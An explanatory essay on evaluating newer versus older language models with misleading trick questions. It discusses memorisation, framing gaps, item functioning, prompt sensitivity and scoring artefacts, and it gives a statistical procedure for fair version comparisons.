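Once a trick question is famous, its wording and answer can enter the training data of later models. Jo's paper on the car wash question, dated 25 February 2026, opens with the question, the answer and the reason. A newer model that recommends driving may have learned to look for hidden constraints or just learned this answer.

New questions with the same structure can help tell these apart. For example, an evaluator could ask whether to walk or drive to a garage across the road to have a windscreen replaced. The new questions have to be as hard as the famous ones. The evaluator can check this by testing both sets on an older model trained before the famous questions became public.

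Suppose the older model scores 20% on both sets, while a newer one scores 90% on the famous questions and 50% on the new ones. The newer model has improved by 30 points on questions it can't have memorised. The other 40 points of its 70-point gain on the famous set may come from memorisation. The older model shouldn't be one whose failures were used to choose the famous questions, because that would lower its score on that set alone and exaggerate the effect of memorisation.

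Matched controls are another check, because a model that has only memorised the answer "drive" will probably get the gift card version wrong. In an experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, memorised riddles misled models in a similar way.

Designers can also keep some questions private, as SimpleBench does. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set to check whether models have overfitted to the public questions. A much higher score on the public set would suggest overfitting, if both sets were equally hard to begin with.

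Ovcharov tested whether models had memorised the judges' exam, which had been public since July 2024. The test hid one wrong option and asked a model to reproduce it, since nobody could work out the examiner's exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of 406 cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ended before the exam was published, did so in 5.1% of the cases it didn't refuse, so some of the matches may be guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were no better at guessing the answers to questions whose hidden option they could reproduce than to other questions. They may have memorised parts of the exam, but there is no evidence that this raised their scores.

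Deleting questions suspected of leaking does not reliably fix a test. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) describes a detector that missed about 14% of leaked questions and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. After the deletions, scores could still be substantially inflated, and the remaining questions might no longer represent the original test.

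## Comparing versions that respond differently to wording

A test made up only of misleading questions measures two things at once: how well a version solves the problems, and how much the wording lowers its accuracy. Choosing fresh questions fairly doesn't separate them. Let C be a version's accuracy under clear framing, and M its accuracy on the same problems under misleading framing. The framing gap is G = C − M, so M = C − G. Subtracting the older version's figures from the newer version's gives

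M_new − M_old = (C_new − C_old) − (G_new − G_old)

The difference in accuracy between two versions on misleading questions therefore equals their difference on clear questions minus the difference in their gaps. The invented accuracies below show the three cases that matter.

| Case | Older version, clear / misleading (%) | Newer version, clear / misleading (%) | Change on clear (points) | Change on misleading (points) |
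|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 70 / 50 | 80 / 60 | +10 | +10 |
| A larger gap hides progress | 70 / 60 | 80 / 60 | +10 | 0 |
| A smaller gap imitates progress | 70 / 50 | 70 / 65 | 0 | +15 |

Misleading questions alone compare the two versions correctly only when their gaps are equal. In the second case, the newer version solves more problems but also loses more to the wording, so it appears not to have improved. If the gap grew by more than clear accuracy did, the newer version would look worse. In the third case, it solves no more of the clear problems but is harder to mislead, which helps people who write confusing questions but isn't a gain in problem-solving.

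Real results can combine these cases. On the 64 trivialised puzzles that Malek and colleagues also reworded, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 17 points in the misleading form (50% against 33%) but by only 7 in the reworded form (59% against 52%). The other 10 points of o1's lead came from the smaller gap between its scores on the two forms (9 points against GPT-4o's 19).

### A reversal within the margin of error

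Two Gemini models in the same table change places when the wording changes:

| Model | Misleading (%) | Reworded (%) | Framing gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Difference | +2 | −4 | −6 |

The identity holds, since 2 = −4 − (−6). Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead on the misleading puzzles only because it has the smaller gap. But with 64 problems, the reversal depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro getting one more answer right than the other model on the misleading puzzles (35 against 34) and three fewer on the reworded ones (42 against 45).

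If the two models had answered separate random samples of n problems, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would be about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This comes to 17 points for the misleading puzzles and 16 for the reworded ones, far more than the differences of 2 and 4 points. It is too pessimistic, though, because both models answered the same problems. A paired calculation uses only the problems on which the models disagreed. If one model alone solved b of them and the other alone solved c, the margin is about

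1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The published totals don't reveal b and c. The margin would be smallest if Gemini 2.0 Flash solved every reworded puzzle that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved, plus three more. It would then be 5.2 points, still larger than the difference, which is 4.7 points before rounding. If, for example, Flash solved nine puzzles that Pro missed and Pro solved six that Flash missed, the margin would be about 12 points. At that rate of disagreement, it would take about 400 problems to bring the margin down to the size of the difference.

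The reworded puzzles may also favour Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it and o1 drafted them, although Malek and colleagues then checked the drafts and edited them where necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed six of the 97 original puzzles when people marked its answers, but it missed 18 in the table for 64 of those puzzles, so the two tables can't come from the same answers marked in the same way. On all 97 trivialised puzzles, marked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 25 points. The reversal illustrates the identity well, but it is poor evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash was better at easy reasoning. The two models also come from different product lines, so one isn't simply the successor of the other.

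### Questions that are harder for one group

Designers of school tests have long dealt with a similar problem. A word problem about cricket scores may be harder for a pupil who has never seen a match than for an equally able pupil who has. Such an item shows differential item functioning, meaning that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in the groups' average scores doesn't establish this, because one group may know more.

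The Mantel–Haenszel method tests for differential item functioning by sorting people into bands with similar total scores. It compares the two groups' odds of answering the item correctly within each band, then combines these comparisons into a single odds ratio, α. A ratio of 1 means that the item is equally hard for both groups at equal ability. Testers usually convert the ratio to the scale −2.35 ln α. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), they call the effect negligible if its size is below 1 and large if it is 1.5 or more. If one group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the other group has about a 39% chance at equal ability at the first threshold and 35% at the second.

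Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched the models on their overall tendency to refuse, the two developers' models responded differently to 13 items. When they then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, only one item still showed a difference.

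Most of the 13 items may therefore have stood out because the overall score mixed different behaviours. For example, whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends partly on whether it memorised the text. But Stewart and colleagues note that the narrower scores could also mask real differences between the developers, because they are calculated from the same items. Their other comparison shows why matching matters. Models available only through their developers' services averaged 0.776 and open-weight models averaged 0.507, but no item stood out after the researchers matched the two groups.

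The effect can be much larger when the wording changes completely. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions in English and other languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, were unusually hard or easy in the other language. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the figure was 31.8%.

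Neither study compares versions, and the standard method would have trouble doing so because it needs many members in each group and a version is a single model. Running that model many times shows how much its answers vary but doesn't add members. The framing gap avoids this problem by applying the same reasoning to a class of questions. If two versions are equally accurate on the clear problems, they have equal ability in this sense, and any difference in accuracy on the misleading ones is a difference in sensitivity.

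### Why one ability scale fails

Many comparisons of models assume that each has a single level of ability. The simplest statistical version of this assumption, the Rasch model, gives the probability p of a correct answer as

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ + β

where θ is the model's ability and β is how easy the item is. A version with a higher θ should do better on every item. A common extension lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, but it keeps the same order of models on every item.

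That equation can't describe two versions that differ in their sensitivity to wording. Suppose misleading wording subtracts a penalty, s, from the right-hand side, and each version has its own penalty. For items with β = 0, an older version with θ = 0.5 and s = 0.5 scores 62% under clear framing and 50% under misleading framing. A newer one with θ = 1 and s = 1.5 scores 73% and 38%. Without separate penalties, no single value of θ for each version can put the newer one ahead under clear framing and behind under misleading framing. Which version gets the higher combined score depends on the test's mix of clear and misleading questions.

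The formula also shows that the framing gap can shrink between versions even when the wording has the same effect on the odds of a correct answer. A penalty of 1 lowers one version's accuracy from 50% to 27%, a gap of 23 points, but lowers a stronger version's from 95% to 87%, a gap of about 8. Better problem-solving can therefore account for part of a fall in the framing gap.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that models with similar scores can answer in opposite ways. They analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task asks whether a person in a story is telling the truth. BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "yes" and none of the 128 where it was "no", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. They scored 48.8% and 51.2% on the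 task, respectively.

Luo and colleagues added a term to the Rasch model for how well each language model's strengths match each item, and another for its tendency to do better when a particular answer is correct. Two language models, one based on Phi-3-mini and the other on DeepSeek-R1, differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. When the researchers left the answer tendency out of the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

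The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment moved the ranking further from the one the researchers got by scoring the text of the answers instead of their letters, and the correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88. As Luo and colleagues conclude, nobody can call one ranking better without first stating what the ranking should measure.

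### Prompts that suit one version better than another

Instructions can also affect versions differently, even when the question isn't misleading. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that how well a prompt format works for one model is only weakly related to how well it works for another, according to the summary in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026). In a large 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, paraphrasing the instructions changed models' scores and rankings. Both studies mainly compared different models, which leaves open how a model's response to wording changes when its developer updates it.

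Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this. They had models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3 and counted how often the grade matched a human assessor's. One prompt asked for the grade directly, while the other used a fixed list of questions about the passage and derived the grade from the answers. The table shows the results for search data from 2019.

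| Prompt | GPT-4o Mini (%) | GPT-5 Mini (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grade | 55.8 | 35.6 | −20.2 |
| List of questions | 39.0 | 45.1 | +6.1 |

An evaluator who used only the direct prompt would conclude that the newer model was much worse, while one who used only the list of questions would conclude that it was better. In the 2020 data, the direct prompt produces the same large drop, but the gain with the list of questions shrinks to 1 point.

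The drop probably comes more from a change in how strictly the model grades than from a lost ability to recognise relevant passages. With the direct prompt, the correlation between the model's grades and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 in the 2019 data, and from 0.55 to 0.54 in the 2020 data. GPT-5 Mini evidently ranked passages nearly as well but used different cutoffs between grades. This is still a serious failure for anyone whose software relies on the exact grades.

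Individual answers changed more than the totals did. Yu and colleagues write that, with the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of its predecessor's correct judgements. Accuracy fell too far for that to be right, so 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, and GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the correct ones. Smaller updates lost far fewer, with a loss of 2.3% of all judgements between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

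The claim that strict instructions help an older model but hold back a newer one is better known but has weaker support. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) calls this a "prompting inversion". Its strict prompt told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine, use only the numbers and relationships given, and avoid outside common sense. Its simpler prompt told the model to think step by step. On 100 school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with the strict prompt and 93% with the simple one, while GPT-5 scored 97% and 99%.

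Each of these differences depends on a handful of answers from a single run. Khan then gave GPT-5 all 1,317 problems, and the simple prompt scored higher, 96.4% to 94.0%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But Khan didn't give GPT-4o the full set, so the part of the claim about the older model still depends on four answers out of 100. The paper's details are also unreliable. It lists a GPT-5 identifier dated October 2024, months before OpenAI released the model, and its examples of errors that the strict prompt prevented include a solution that reached the right answer.

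The proposed mechanism is still plausible. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. Most people would take this to mean that Ben's phone is two years old, but a model that has to avoid common sense could conclude that it is three. A rule that stops one version from inventing facts might make another reject the ordinary meaning of a phrase.

### Sensitivity that the scoring creates

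Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how evaluators mark answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts for each test. They first scored the models with common automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options or extracting an answer in a fixed format. They then had a language model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

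On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the automatic method ranked four open-weight models very differently depending on the prompt. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30, where 1 means the same order every time. With a model as judge, the correlation rose to 0.92, and the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points with the model judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, though a range of 1.7 would fit.

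Their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact is too strong for harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions across 12 prompts, changing the prompt changed whether the answer was correct for 48% of the questions, even though average accuracy hardly changed.

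The prompts in this experiment differed in their instructions and answer format. None of them made a wrong answer more attractive, so the results aren't evidence that better scoring would remove framing gaps.

Using a model as judge adds another prompt whose wording can affect the comparison. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the rankings of four models that resulted from rewording the judge's instructions in five ways. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For SQuAD v2, a reading test, tau was only 0.18. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to last.

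### One family puzzle with different numbers

Changing the numbers in a problem can matter more than changing the instructions. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used one short puzzle, which asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per prompt.

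GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version of the puzzle and almost never on another. This happened with three kinds of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully. Control questions showed that the models could do the separate steps, whichever numbers the question used. They could work out how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls are in the family. The number of girls is also the answer to the original puzzle, so the difficulty seems to lie in taking the brother's point of view.

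These swings could easily be mistaken for framing gaps, but they aren't, because the numbers don't point to a wrong answer. An evaluator who happened to use the hardest numbers in the misleading question and the easiest in the clear one would measure a gap of nearly 100 points, even if the wording had no effect. Each clear question therefore needs the same numbers as its misleading counterpart, and the test needs several sets of numbers.

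Models that score similarly on a harder test can also score very differently on the puzzle. Two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions scored 70.0% and 72.6% on the AIME 2024 problems. On a puzzle variant about male and female friends, the first scored 53.7% and the second 0.3%.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the original puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on an unpublished variant that involved both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original had entered its training data. A month is a short time for that to happen, and the variant may also be harder because it has two named people to keep track of. They showed that their explanation is possible by training a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but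 it still failed the variant. An evaluator who had used only the published puzzle would have seen a large improvement that didn't carry over to the closely related variant.

### The same prompt or the best prompt for each

A prompt shared by every version may suit one of them better than the others. The alternative is to look for the best prompt for each. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, did this automatically for five models from 2024 on eight tasks. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings with default prompts and with optimised instructions was only 0.23. With five models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers tau by 0.2, and the researchers didn't repeat the optimisation, so small score differences and chance may account for some of the change in ranking.

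*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) gives clearer evidence of why the choice of prompt matters. On MedCalc-Bench, which involves calculations from patients' notes, the reasoning model o3 Mini scored 34.0% with the standard prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, scored 21.0%. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score to 35.3%, while o3 Mini's stayed at about 34%. o3 Mini had led by 13 points almost entirely because it already worked step by step.

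Rankings changed on five of the seven tests when each model got its best prompt, but some of the changes were tiny. On MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU, o3 Mini's lead of 0.8 points became a lead of 2.2 points for Claude, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. Aali and colleagues also picked the best of five results on the test itself, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. Choosing the prompt on separate questions would avoid this.

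Optimising prompts can itself bias a comparison if one version gets more attention than the other. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. It found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change the ranking. A developer creates the same imbalance by spending weeks tuning a prompt for a new release and then testing the old release on a default prompt.

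How well a prompt transfers between models is hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that researchers optimised for one model helped all seven others. Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the other models worse. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, in which the old prompt worked about as well as the versions engineers adapted for the new model.

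A company that will keep its prompt when it changes models should test both versions with that prompt. Someone who wants to know what each version can do should use the best prompt for each, and spend equal effort finding them. In a test of misleading framing, though, those prompts must not warn the model about the framing. Telling the model to look for irrelevant sentences may recover many lost points, but the remaining gap will then measure only how the framing affects a model that has been warned.

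### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps keep apart the effects that a single set of tricky questions combines.

1. Write each problem in a clear and a misleading version with the same numbers and the same answer. Have people check that the clear version doesn't give the answer away.
2. Write several wordings of both versions, and use different numbers across problems, so that one lucky phrase or number can't decide the result.
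3. Add controls in which the tempting answer is right. These reveal whether a version has become more selective or just more suspicious.
4. Use fresh problems, and don't choose them by looking at which ones either version fails.
5. Fix the reasoning setting, the length limit, the tools and any hidden instructions from the service. If a version offers several reasoning settings, report each separately.
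6. Run every wording several times on both versions. Mark the meaning of the answers, count refusals separately, and have people check a sample without knowing which version wrote it.
7. Calculate the differences problem by problem, and give an interval for each average difference.

For the last step, first average each version's results over the wordings and repeated runs of a problem. For problem i, let x_i be the newer version's accuracy minus the older version's under clear framing, and let y_i be the same difference under misleading framing. The average of x_i estimates the change in clear accuracy, and the average of y_i the change in misleading accuracy. The average of x_i − y_i estimates the change in the framing gap. For any of these, an approximate 95% interval is

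average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation across problems) / √n

Here n is the number of problems, no matter how many wordings and runs each one has. Ten wordings of one puzzle reduce the noise in that puzzle's result, but we learn little from them about how a version would do on other puzzles. When there are few problems, or nearly all the differences are zero, resampling whole problems at random gives a more trustworthy interval.

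A comparison of capability should use accuracy on clearly worded questions, with each version's prompt chosen using a separate set of problems. The exception is when the capability is something like noticing an unstated condition without help. That comparison should use accuracy on the misleading questions together with their controls.

Reliability in use depends on how often people's questions are misleading. If that share is q, and the questions are otherwise like those in the test, a version's expected accuracy is

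(1 − q) × C + q × M = C − qG

The newer version is more reliable if its gain in accuracy on clear questions is larger than q times the increase in its gap, where q is the share of questions that are misleading and the gap is the drop in accuracy from clear to misleading questions. If the differences between the two Gemini models were real, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be more reliable only where more than three quarters of the questions were misleading. Estimating q requires a sample of real questions, and both accuracies should be measured with the prompt and settings that users will have.
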